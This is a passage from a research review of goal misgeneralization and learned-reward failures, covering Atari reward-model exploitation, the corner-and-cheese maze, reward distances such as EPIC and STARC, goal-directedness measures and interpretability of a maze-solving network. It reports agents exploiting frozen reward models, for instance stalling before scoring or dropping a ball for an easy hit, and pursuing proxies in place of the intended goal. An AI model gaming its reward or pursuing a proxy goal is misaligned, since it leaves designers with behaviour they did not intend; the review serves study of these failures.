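The trap is possible in the example because the agent can reach the rewarding state only occasionally but can stay as long as it likes in a state that is valuable but unrewarding. The same is true of a maze where reaching the cheese ends the episode, since the mouse can reach the cheese only once but can wait beside it until time runs out.

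### The ladder and the window

Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agent did much worse than the original. During training, the reward from the frozen model kept rising while the agent's game score fell sharply.

Marklund and colleagues describe the behaviour in two of these games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the character has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the new agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, a suspect hides behind a window, and the agent walked left and right below it instead of jumping up to make the catch. Sometimes it did jump and missed, which suggests that it also received learned reward for almost catching the suspect. Marklund and colleagues treat that as a separate fault.

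They present the ladder and the window as real cases of conflation, but human anticipation may have had nothing to do with them. The frozen reward models seem to have come from runs in which a program compared the clips using only game points. Ibarz and colleagues give a simpler explanation. Each choice applies to a whole clip, so the reward model learns only roughly when the points arrive, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. Here, it could do so by stopping just before the scoring event. Some of their runs also used automatic labels that always ranked a clip of the expert above a clip of the agent from when it had only imitated the recordings. These labels could reward climbing ladders simply because the expert climbed them.

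The runs with human annotators fit Marklund and colleagues' account better. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The annotators had been told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

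Agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. While comparisons continued, the annotator could mark down each new trick once the agent began to use it. Because of these corrections, continued feedback is a good way to train an agent, but a good final score doesn't show that the reward model is sound.

### Scoring states where target and proxy differ

The cheapest test of a learned reward needs no agent. The experimenter freezes the reward model, gives it pictures in which target and proxy are apart, and reads off the rewards. For the maze, the three reward functions that fitted the training clips would give these results:

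| What the picture shows | Cheese reward | Corner reward | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse at cheese in the corner | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mouse at cheese elsewhere | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Mouse in an empty corner | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Mouse anywhere else | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third rows tell the functions apart, and neither situation occurs in training.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) tests a learned reward model in a gridworld. The model was trained directly on the true rewards from an expert's play, so its data contained no human error, and it closely matched the true reward on that play. But a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that affect a network's output, suggested that the model had learned a different rule. In a changed version of the gridworld, the model's outputs differed significantly from the true reward. They would have led an agent to an object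 that destroys the goal, for a true return of zero.

Experimenters can test a trained agent's estimates of future reward in a similar way, as Langosco and colleagues did with CoinRun. With either kind of network, the test covers only the proxies that the experimenters thought to include in the pictures. It also doesn't show how an agent trained on the reward would behave. A mouse trained on the equal mixture might go to whichever of the two is nearer, or visit both if the episode allows it.

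### Training a new agent on the learned reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) turned Ibarz and colleagues' frozen-reward experiment into a general test. They call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the *sampler* and the new agent that trains on the frozen reward the *relearner*. They argue that if only the sampler behaves well, the method has learned a policy and should not be described as learning a reward function. Their annotator was also a program with access to the true reward.

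In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's training during reward learning from 1 million to 8 million steps, keeping the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. With more training, the sampler ran better but the relearners did worse. They suspect that a skilled sampler produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the poor movements that a new agent starts with.

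A smaller environment, with two rooms joined by a doorway, shows the problem more directly. The agent receives reward for staying in the inner room. Samplers mostly stay there, so few comparisons involve the outer room, and the reward model's outputs for it are largely arbitrary. Sometimes the model assigns a spot in the outer room a higher reward than anywhere in the inner room. The sampler never finds that spot, but a relearner may go there and stay. With a single reward network, some relearners got almost no true reward. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, the arbitrary peaks partly cancelled and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. They warn that averaging may not help in larger tasks.

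*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeats the test for a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty reward function, and reports better results than earlier work. New agents did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for far longer than the agent used during the repair. The paper recommends training both for the same number of steps. That may work in practice, but the reward function is still faulty if longer training makes performance worse.

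None of these experiments would have caught the corner reward. A relearner trained in the same mazes would go to the corner, find the cheese there and get a perfect true score. Catching the error requires training the relearner in mazes where the cheese has moved. This also separates the two possible faults, because the relearner now gets plenty of evidence about what the learned reward function rewards. If it goes to the empty corner while a second agent, trained in the same mazes on the true reward, goes to the cheese, the fault is in the learned reward function.

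### Changing features that should not matter

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six grid tasks with features that can mislead a reward model. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. The water doesn't affect the true reward. But if an agent walks straight to the goal and stops, the water becomes calm only at the goal, so a reward for calm water fits the comparisons as well as a reward for being at the goal. An agent trained on the calm-water reward could earn it by stopping anywhere.

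In the other three tasks, the goal has a usual place or colour in about 90% of training levels. The goal cell beyond a row of lava is in one particular location, the correct door is in the upper wall, and the key the agent should fetch is yellow while other objects are not. These regularities disappear in the test levels.

Chen and colleagues learned a reward five times for each task and trained an agent on each learned reward. The average return depended mainly on how many of the five reward models had learned the misleading feature. In the version with lava and a glass of water, the standard method averaged 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, so a designer who ran it only once could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. The −1 for standing in lava evidently didn't prevent reward models from scoring calm water as success.

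Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that when the reward was hand-written, including about 10% distinguishing levels largely prevented the failure in the corner maze. Chen and colleagues' reward models still often learned the proxy with roughly the same share. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but a reward model would plausibly need a larger share, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons, while the mouse learned from over a million mazes.

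Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such errors systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* and found that irrelevant features, mistakes in the comparisons and hidden parts of the state can each make a learned reward worse. Agents trained on the faulty rewards moved into situations the comparisons had not covered, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. Ibarz and colleagues' results partly support the finding about mistakes. Their human annotators chose wrongly in 5% to 10% of comparisons, which made little difference in most games but did serious damage in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

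In a game, the experimenter can test this directly by changing only the water or the colour of the key in a picture and checking whether the learned reward changes. If it does, the reward model is using a feature it should ignore.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Testing features one at a time is slow, and researchers would like a single number for how far a learned reward is from the true one. Subtracting one function from the other doesn't work, because two functions can differ everywhere and still favour the same behaviour. In 2020, Adam Gleave and four co-authors proposed a distance called EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which discounts such harmless differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form:

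$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

The capital letters *S*, *A* and *S′* stand for states and actions drawn at random from a distribution that the experimenter chooses. This step removes any potential-based shaping. The distance then depends on the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions:

$$D(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho\left(C(R_1),C(R_2)\right)}{2}}$$

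Correlation doesn't change with scale or added constants, so using it also removes most of Amin and Singh's representational differences. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0 and opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

The same two reward functions can look identical or very different, depending on where the transitions come from. If rewards are rare and the cheese reward and the corner reward disagree on a share *a* of the transitions that each rewards, the distance is about √(*a*/2). In the training mazes, *a* is zero, so the distance is zero. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of mazes, the distance is about 0.07, and if it is outside the corner in all of them, the distance is 0.71.

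A learned reward can also be a small distance from the true reward and still lead to very different behaviour. In Marklund and colleagues' example, three equally weighted states have true rewards of 0, −1 and 20 and learned rewards of 0, 1 and 20. The distance is only 0.04, but the best policy for the learned rewards is the worst one for the true rewards.

Later distances address some of these weaknesses. EPIC's first step averages over transitions that may be impossible, where a learned reward can output anything. In 2022, Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed DARD, which uses a model of the environment to concentrate on transitions that can roughly happen. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed STARC, a family of distances that take account of how the environment works. They proved that a small STARC distance limits how much true return an agent can lose by optimising the learned reward.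 This should rule out the trap in the three-state example, but the guarantee is for one environment and doesn't extend to mazes with the cheese elsewhere. All these methods also need the true reward for comparison, which game designers have in their code but which isn't available to people who learn a reward because they cannot write one down.

### A Procgen project that stalled

Procgen seems well suited to these tests because its true rewards are known. In *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick describe an attempt at the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field. They chose CoinRun and three other games: FruitBot, where the agent should eat fruit and avoid other items; StarPilot, a shooting game; and BigFish, where a fish grows by eating smaller ones.

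For each game, they recorded 2,000 episodes on 2,000 levels, played by agents at different stages of training. They then learned rewards with T-REX, which ranks whole episodes and trains the reward model to prefer snippets from the better ones. They varied the number of training episodes from 9 to 1,000 and tested the reward models on unseen levels.

The reward models often picked the better snippet, but the correlation between their outputs and the true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative. A few new agents trained on them did very badly. Plots showed that the models gave negative rewards early in an episode and gradually higher ones later, so they may have learned little more than to give higher rewards as time passed. In many games, long episodes tend to be successful, so elapsed time is a good proxy for success. Makiievskyi and colleagues guessed that the models used the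 background images to estimate how much time had passed.

Training on the true rewards of snippets helped, though it gave the method information it would not normally have. Even then, the FruitBot model learned to give positive rewards for fruit but never negative rewards for other items. Adding more episodes by poor players made no difference, which suggests that the problem was not a lack of penalties in the data, even though skilled agents seldom touch those items.

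The team wanted to test whether learned rewards generalise to new levels, but could not because the rewards were poor to begin with. The cause might have been the method, the new levels or a mistake in the code. They had started a comparison with fixed sequences of levels, which could have distinguished between the first two causes, but had no solid results from it. They also tried EPIC but could not get it to work with their code. Moving the coin in CoinRun would not have been informative at that stage, because the reward models had learned so little. Chen and colleagues' smaller tasks avoid most of this difficulty because, in most of them, at least some reward models learn the right goal.

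### Repairing the data

Chen and colleagues also tried to reduce confusion in reward models by choosing comparisons more carefully. Their method, IMPEC, keeps a sorted list of episodes. It picks the new episode whose place in the list would reveal most about the reward, then finds that place by asking the annotator a few questions. A list of 50 takes about six questions, and each answer also settles many comparisons the annotator is never asked to make. In the task with a movable goal beyond the lava, the average return rose from 3.5 to 7.2. In the other tasks where place or colour was misleading, the gains were small, and they describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong.

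Better selection can't help when no episode separates the target from the proxy, as in the corner mazes, so someone has to create one that does. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a way for people to do this for robot arms by moving objects. People usually correct a robot arm by pushing it. Pushing it away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table and anything else nearby, so the correction has several possible explanations. In the new method, the robot's movement stays fixed and the person edits the scene until that movement is acceptable, which leaves the moved object as the only explanation.

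Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a cup beside it that didn't matter. When they corrected the arm, every model learned to avoid the place where the two objects had been. When they edited the scene instead, one model learned to avoid the laptop wherever it was, two others learned to avoid too wide an area, and an older method did not connect the correction with the laptop. The successful model receives only positions relative to objects, so moving the laptop left changes its input in the same way as moving the arm right, and part of its success therefore comes from its design. The researchers also made all the corrections themselves and have not yet tried the method with other people.

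The idea suits games even better than robots, because a program can move an object exactly and replay the same actions. An annotator could watch the mouse run to the corner, then move the cheese to another square, replay the run and compare the two clips. The mouse's path is identical in both, so the corner reward gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred. If the annotator prefers the clip with the cheese in the corner ten times in a row, those choices have a probability of about one in a thousand under the corner reward but are nearly certain under the cheese reward. This result is evidence against every proxy that depends only on location, even if the annotator never suspected the corner, but not against proxies that move with the cheese, such as "yellow".

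A system could also ask about what the data left unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns to carry coffee from demonstrations that pass a laptop at varying distances. The demonstrators may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to attend to it. The method looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if people were controlling them. The robot then tells people which feature it is uncertain about, here distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

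In simulations, including one on a 5-by-5 grid, these questions recovered the intended reward with fewer extra demonstrations than questions about random features. A study with 12 people and a real robot gave less clear results. Demonstrations given after an explanation slightly improved the learned reward, while those given without one made it slightly worse. But the learning method had given extra weight to the named feature only for demonstrations that followed an explanation. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to all the demonstrations, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Participants did change what they paid attention to, which is some evidence that the explanations worked as intended.

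In a game, this method could catch the kind of side effect that Leike and colleagues tested with a box. Players who had not thought about the box would push it into a corner in some demonstrations and not in others, and the system would ask whether that matters. It would probably not ask about the cheese, because the mouse ends every demonstration exactly at the cheese and exactly in the corner. Its final distance to each never varies, so both features look well taught. To find this gap, a system would have to look for features that never vary separately, then ask the player where the mouse should go when the cheese is not in the corner.

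## Measuring which goal a trained agent pursues

When an agent misses a coin that has moved, its score of zero doesn't show what it was doing instead. To conclude that it pursued a proxy, researchers also need evidence that it kept its skills after the change, a goal that fits its behaviour, and an estimate of how an agent without that goal would have scored.

Shah and colleagues set three requirements for their examples. The agent must do well in training and badly in the new setting, without further training. It must visibly keep some of its skills in the new setting. There must also be a nontrivial task on which it comes close to the best possible score. They call behaviour "consistent with" a goal if it achieves that goal well. The same behaviour can be consistent with several goals, as the partner-following agent's was in training.

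Their definition also requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. If it can't, they would call the result a capability failure, even if the agent looked purposeful.

### How low is low?

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that earlier definitions don't adequately specify what counts as low reward. Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directed behaviour but not the "low reward" that has to accompany it. Shah and colleagues don't give a reference value either, although they show a random agent's score in two examples. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, but an agent can fall short of that return and still do some good.

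Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference values. The *baseline value* *V*∅ is what the designers would get if they deployed no agent at all. The *orthogonal value* *V*⊥ is what they would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, such as a world whose state is drawn at random. A performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

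In one example, people have already brought a 48-by-48 gridworld close to the state they want and are still improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 removes half of what people would otherwise have had.

The full scale doesn't suit CoinRun, because a level nobody plays is worth 0, but that baseline is still useful. An agent that runs past the coin also earns 0, so it achieves nothing but does no harm. The agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres scored far below 0, so its designers would have done better without it.

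### The invisible coin

The invisible-coin runs provide a baseline for CoinRun, the rate at which an agent hits the coin by accident.

Suppose that an agent hits 40% of the coins it cannot see and 55% of those it can. The second figure alone suggests an agent that goes for the coin about half the time. But if *b* is the rate for invisible coins and *c* the rate for visible ones, the share of otherwise missed coins that it collects because it sees them is

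$$\frac{c-b}{1-b}$$

which here is 0.15/0.6, or 25%. In Langosco and colleagues' runs, this share was above zero even for agents trained only with the coin at the far right.

The baseline works because it comes from the same agent, with the same route and habit of jumping at ledges. A random agent would be a poor baseline in CoinRun because it would seldom get far enough to hit anything. Moving around is easy in Monster Gridworld, so Shah and colleagues could use a random agent as a baseline there to check whether trained agents still sought out leftover shields.

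### The wall and the critic

An agent that ignores the coin may be heading for the end of the level, heading for the wall there, or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in two ways.

Their training method uses an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The training algorithm uses these estimates to judge the actor's choices. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped which parts of an image most affected the estimate, and these maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

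This rules out one explanation of the failure, that the critic had learned that coins are valuable but the actor had not yet learned to act on this. It doesn't show what the actor pursues, because the critic doesn't choose moves.

If the actor were heading for the permeable wall, it should have stopped there or turned back after passing through. It kept going right all 114 times, which rules out the wall as its goal. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the character was just left of the wall, so the actor and critic had learned different proxies. Researchers therefore can't infer an actor's goal from its critic, even when the critic is right.

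Neither test shows whether the agent has "move right" as a goal. An agent that only pressed right and jumped whenever something blocked its way would pass through the wall just as reliably, but it would not tend to find another way to the right if that one were closed.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found another sign that the end of the level affects such agents' behaviour. They let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure which move to make. The agent rarely handed over control at a coin in the middle of the level, and did so most often at the far right wall. One interpretation they offer is that the agent realises the coin is missing. A simpler one is that every training episode ended at that spot, so the agent never practised choosing moves there.

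*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) holds that observers can infer what an agent intends by changing its environment and watching whether its behaviour adapts. An agent trained with coins in many places changes its route when the coin moves, while an agent trained with the coin always in the same place doesn't. The inference assumes that the observer and agent share a model of how the environment works, and that the observer can make enough changes to distinguish the candidate goals.

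### Detours

An agent may value several things at once. Experimenters can test for this by placing an object off the agent's best route and watching whether the agent detours to reach it. If it reliably does, it values the object to some degree.

The length of the detour gives a rough minimum for how much. Suppose that cheese is worth 10 and each step multiplies later rewards by 0.999. Delaying the cheese by *k* steps then costs about

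$$10\,(1-0.999^k)\approx 0.01k$$

so a mouse that takes a 20-step detour for a key behaves as if the key were worth at least 0.2, or 2% of the cheese. In Brown and Young's mazes, where each step costs 0.1 and the goal is worth 1, the same detour would cost at least 2, twice the value of the goal, and would be much stronger evidence. The experimenter can move the object further away until the agent stops fetching it. All of this assumes that the agent weighs delay as its training did, which a trained network need not do.

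The surplus keys in the maze of keys and chests were a detour test of this kind. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a newer detour test on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a small grid as text and had to walk to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

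The 75% also needs a baseline. In an open grid, about half of all random moves bring an agent closer to any given object, and 97% of the model's moves here were optimal. A better-controlled version had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and compared each grid with an identical one without the key. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, while an agent with no preference between the routes would do so in about half. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it. The prompt explained what keys and doors were, which may have suggested that the key mattered.

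When an agent doesn't detour to an object, that is weaker evidence about its goal than when it does. The agent may not value the object, but it may also be unable to find a way to it or to see it, as happened when the lines in the yellow-line maze shrank out of sight.

### Agents and devices

These tests depend on a researcher's judgement about what counts as purposeful. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) replace that judgement with a calculation. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can describe the same system mechanically or in terms of beliefs and goals, and use whichever description works better. A mechanical description works better for a falling stone, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the curve of its path. For a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its network's weights.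 A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

The calculation compares two explanations of a path τ. The *agent mixture* averages over possible goals, here written as reward functions *R*, and the *device mixture* averages over fixed rules *d* for reacting to what is in front of the system:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

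The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If agents and devices start out equally likely, the probability that the path came from an agent is

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

In Orseau and colleagues' gridworld, the possible goals are four coloured balloons. A device sees only the cell in front of it and remembers only its last move. There are six kinds of cell and four moves, so a device is a table of 24 responses, one for each combination of cell and last move. There are about 280 trillion such tables.

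Suppose the system takes 20 steps in a straight line towards the red balloon without reaching it. The agent model allows for mistakes and averages over every possible error rate, which gives 20 correct moves in a row a probability of 1/21. Red is one of four possible goals, so the agent mixture gives these moves a probability of at least 1/84. In the device mixture, the system has responded in the same way to the same situation 20 times, which has a probability of 1/1,771 under Orseau and colleagues' formula. The moves are therefore about 21 times as probable under the agent mixture. A path that bends around obstacles towards the balloon would usually increase this ratio, because the device explanation has to specify the right response to every new situation, while the agent explanation only has to specify the goal.

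Langosco and colleagues used this comparison to define goal misgeneralization. A policy has misgeneralized if it earns low reward in the new setting and the agent mixture, on average, gives its paths a higher probability than the device mixture does. They checked the definition on four kinds of path in a gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal. The two middle columns give the negative logarithm of each mixture's probability, so a smaller number means that the mixture explains the path better.

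| Path | As an agent | As a device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze, reaches the goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, goes to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, gets stuck | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal and start moved, reaches the goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The stuck path is the only one that looks more like a device. The comparison doesn't separate the path to the old place from the fully successful one, since both are purposeful, but the reward does. To find out which goal the agent pursued, the same calculation can rank the goals by how well each explains the path:

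$$\eta(R\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Langosco and colleagues didn't apply the test to CoinRun, and they explain why it is hard to use in larger environments. Someone has to list the possible goals and decide how plausible each is. In a gridworld, the goals can be the squares, but in CoinRun they would have to include coins, walls, directions and anything else a network might respond to. The test also requires the probability of a path under each goal. A small grid allows an exact solution, but in CoinRun the most faithful method would be to train a new agent for every candidate goal. The framework also doesn't naturally extend to several interacting agents.

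### Later measures of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares each goal with random guessing instead of with the list of devices. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance an observer can predict the agent's moves if the observer knows only that the agent pursues a goal *U* with some degree of competence.

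$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here π_β is a policy that pursues *U* with competence β and is otherwise as random as possible, and |*A*| is the number of available moves. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that move a probability of 80%, for an average log probability of −0.50. Predicting each move with equal probability gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, and so does a mouse that always runs away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

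In a 4-by-10 gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues took the best policy for each of several goals and made the goal easier by enlarging the success region from one square to four. The score for that goal fell because, as with the invisible coin, success is weaker evidence of pursuing a goal when an agent without that goal would often succeed too. When the score was instead computed for whichever goal best fitted the policy, it stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest squares of the region and so fitted a narrower goal.

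The measure still needs levels that distinguish the target from the proxy. In mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, the cheese reward and the corner reward are identical, so the corner mouse gets the same score for both. MacDermott and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest looking at how behaviour changes when the environment does. They also warn that the result depends on which variables the researcher measures. Any fixed policy looks perfectly directed towards its own actions, and the measure will miss a goal that nobody thought of. Computing the measure for large environments may be infeasible, and they tried it only on small ones.

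Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. One of their objections concerns a maze with no cheese. Wandering at random there is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so MEG gives every mouse a score of zero. They argue that because zero is also the highest possible score in this maze, every mouse is equally directed towards the missing cheese. This objection seems weak, since zero most naturally means that the maze provides no evidence either way.

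Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece, any piece, or an end to its hunger, and each of these goals can be specified in ever finer detail. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That may be enough for the designer of the corner maze, who only needs to know whether the cheese or the corner better predicts the mouse's moves. But such a result never rules out a third description that predicts them better still.

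For language models, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that earlier measures confuse willingness with ability. It uses subtasks to estimate what each model can do, then measures how fully the model uses those abilities on a larger task that combines them. Most models didn't use them fully. This roughly turns Shah and colleagues' condition, that the agent be capable of the intended goal, into a score. The score shows how fully a model applies its abilities to the goal it was given, but it would not identify a different goal that the model pursued instead.

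### Inside the network

A behavioural test covers only the levels researchers have built. If they could find a goal inside the network, they might be able to predict what the agent would do in levels they haven't tried.

A CoinRun agent's internal features may contain little information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on levels with moved coins to decide, at each step, whether the agent or an expert should act. The controller that received the game image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features. It called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, and its calls came mostly near ledges. Information about the coin's location would have helped this controller, so Trinh and colleagues infer that the features don't represent the coin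 at all.

This evidence is indirect, since a controller can fail to use available information. Langosco and colleagues' agents also reacted slightly to visible coins, so some information about the coin must have affected their output. But if the network does not represent coins, it is less clear that it could quickly learn to collect them, and the best-known example of goal misgeneralization might not meet Shah and colleagues' stricter definition.

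In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, supervised by Alexander Turner, examined one of the 3.5-million-parameter networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region.

The researchers first studied the mouse's behaviour. These mazes have no loops, so there is one direct route to the cheese and one to the corner, and the two routes often split at a *decision square*. From 10,000 mazes, the researchers kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the training region. The mouse had to leave the route to the corner to reach the cheese, so each maze was in effect a detour test. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them.

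The mouse's choice was partly predictable from three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between those two squares, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when these distances were short. A simple statistical model using these distances predicted the choice correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

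Mini and colleagues then looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which outputs 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 by 16 numbers. They found 11 channels by eye that had high values at the position corresponding to the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affect the choice mainly through the position of the cheese, but they also carry something else, since some moves changed even when the position was the same.

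The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, raising a score that is roughly the probability of the right move at each step from 0.647 to 0.695 in 13-by-13 mazes. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

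A third kind of edit used the difference between the layer's output with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese. The researchers also took the difference between the layer's output for a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and its output for the original maze. Adding this difference drew the mouse to the corner. Applying both edits together produced both effects. However, adding the cheese difference didn't make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it less likely to go to the corner.

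These edits are easier to interpret as changes to what the mouse perceives than to what it wants. In many mazes, subtracting the cheese difference had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and the researchers think the subtraction probably removes the network's ability to see cheese at that location. A difference computed in one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a stored desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is.

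Later researchers read plans as well as positions from networks. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal state could predict which squares the agent would later step onto and which way it would push the boxes. Arghal and colleagues recovered a rough map from their language model, showing the approximate positions of the model and its goal, and found that the model's moves were broadly consistent with the map. Such a map helps to separate errors of perception from wrong goals. A model that walks to the wrong square because its internal map places the goal there may still be pursuing the intended goal.

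### One wrong goal or several

Langosco and colleagues say the maze agent learned to go to the upper right corner. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals, which become active in different situations.

A single corner goal clearly doesn't fit the network they studied, which left the route to the corner to go for the cheese in most of the test mazes. A pure corner goal also wouldn't have worked in training, because the cheese could be anywhere in a 5-by-5 region and a mouse that stopped at the exact corner would often have missed it. The network had to learn something about cheese to earn its reward. A single corner goal does fit the networks trained with the cheese in the exact corner or in a 2-by-2 region well, since they didn't pursue cheese outside the top right area.

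A mouse could also choose nearby cheese without having several goals. It might have one fixed goal in which both the cheese and the corner have some value, and prefer whichever it can get sooner. Or it might head for the corner and pick up any cheese it comes close to.

Straight-line distance could distinguish between these accounts. A mouse that weighs rewards by how soon it can get them should care only about the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for steps, and concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of getting it. But the effect is small, and leaving that distance out lowers the accuracy of the predictions only from 82.4% to 81.7%. In 13 networks trained with regions of different sizes, the estimated effect was zero in three and slightly reversed in one.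 The researchers are more cautious about this distance than about the number of steps.

Whether "cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner" is one goal or two depends partly on how one describes it, as Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity would suggest. The agents-and-devices framework can accommodate either answer. Orseau and colleagues included a version in which an agent may switch goals and still count as an agent, provided it switches rarely.

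If the mouse's choice varies with distance, its failure rate depends on where the experimenters put the cheese. The same network would seldom fail in mazes with the cheese close to the decision square and often fail in mazes with the cheese far away. A single failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how far the target was from the agent's route to the proxy.

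## What decides whether an agent learns the target or the proxy

When the cheese is always in the corner, a mouse earns the same reward whether it learns to seek the cheese or the corner, yet the mice in these experiments consistently learned to go to the corner. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why an agent learns one goal when another fits its training equally well.

### Simplicity, visibility, frequency, history and chance

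Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended goal does. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "find the coin, then touch it". A 2022 forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, gives a possible reason why simplicity matters, but includes no experiment. The post argues that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters, so more combinations of parameters produce it. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to land on the surface.

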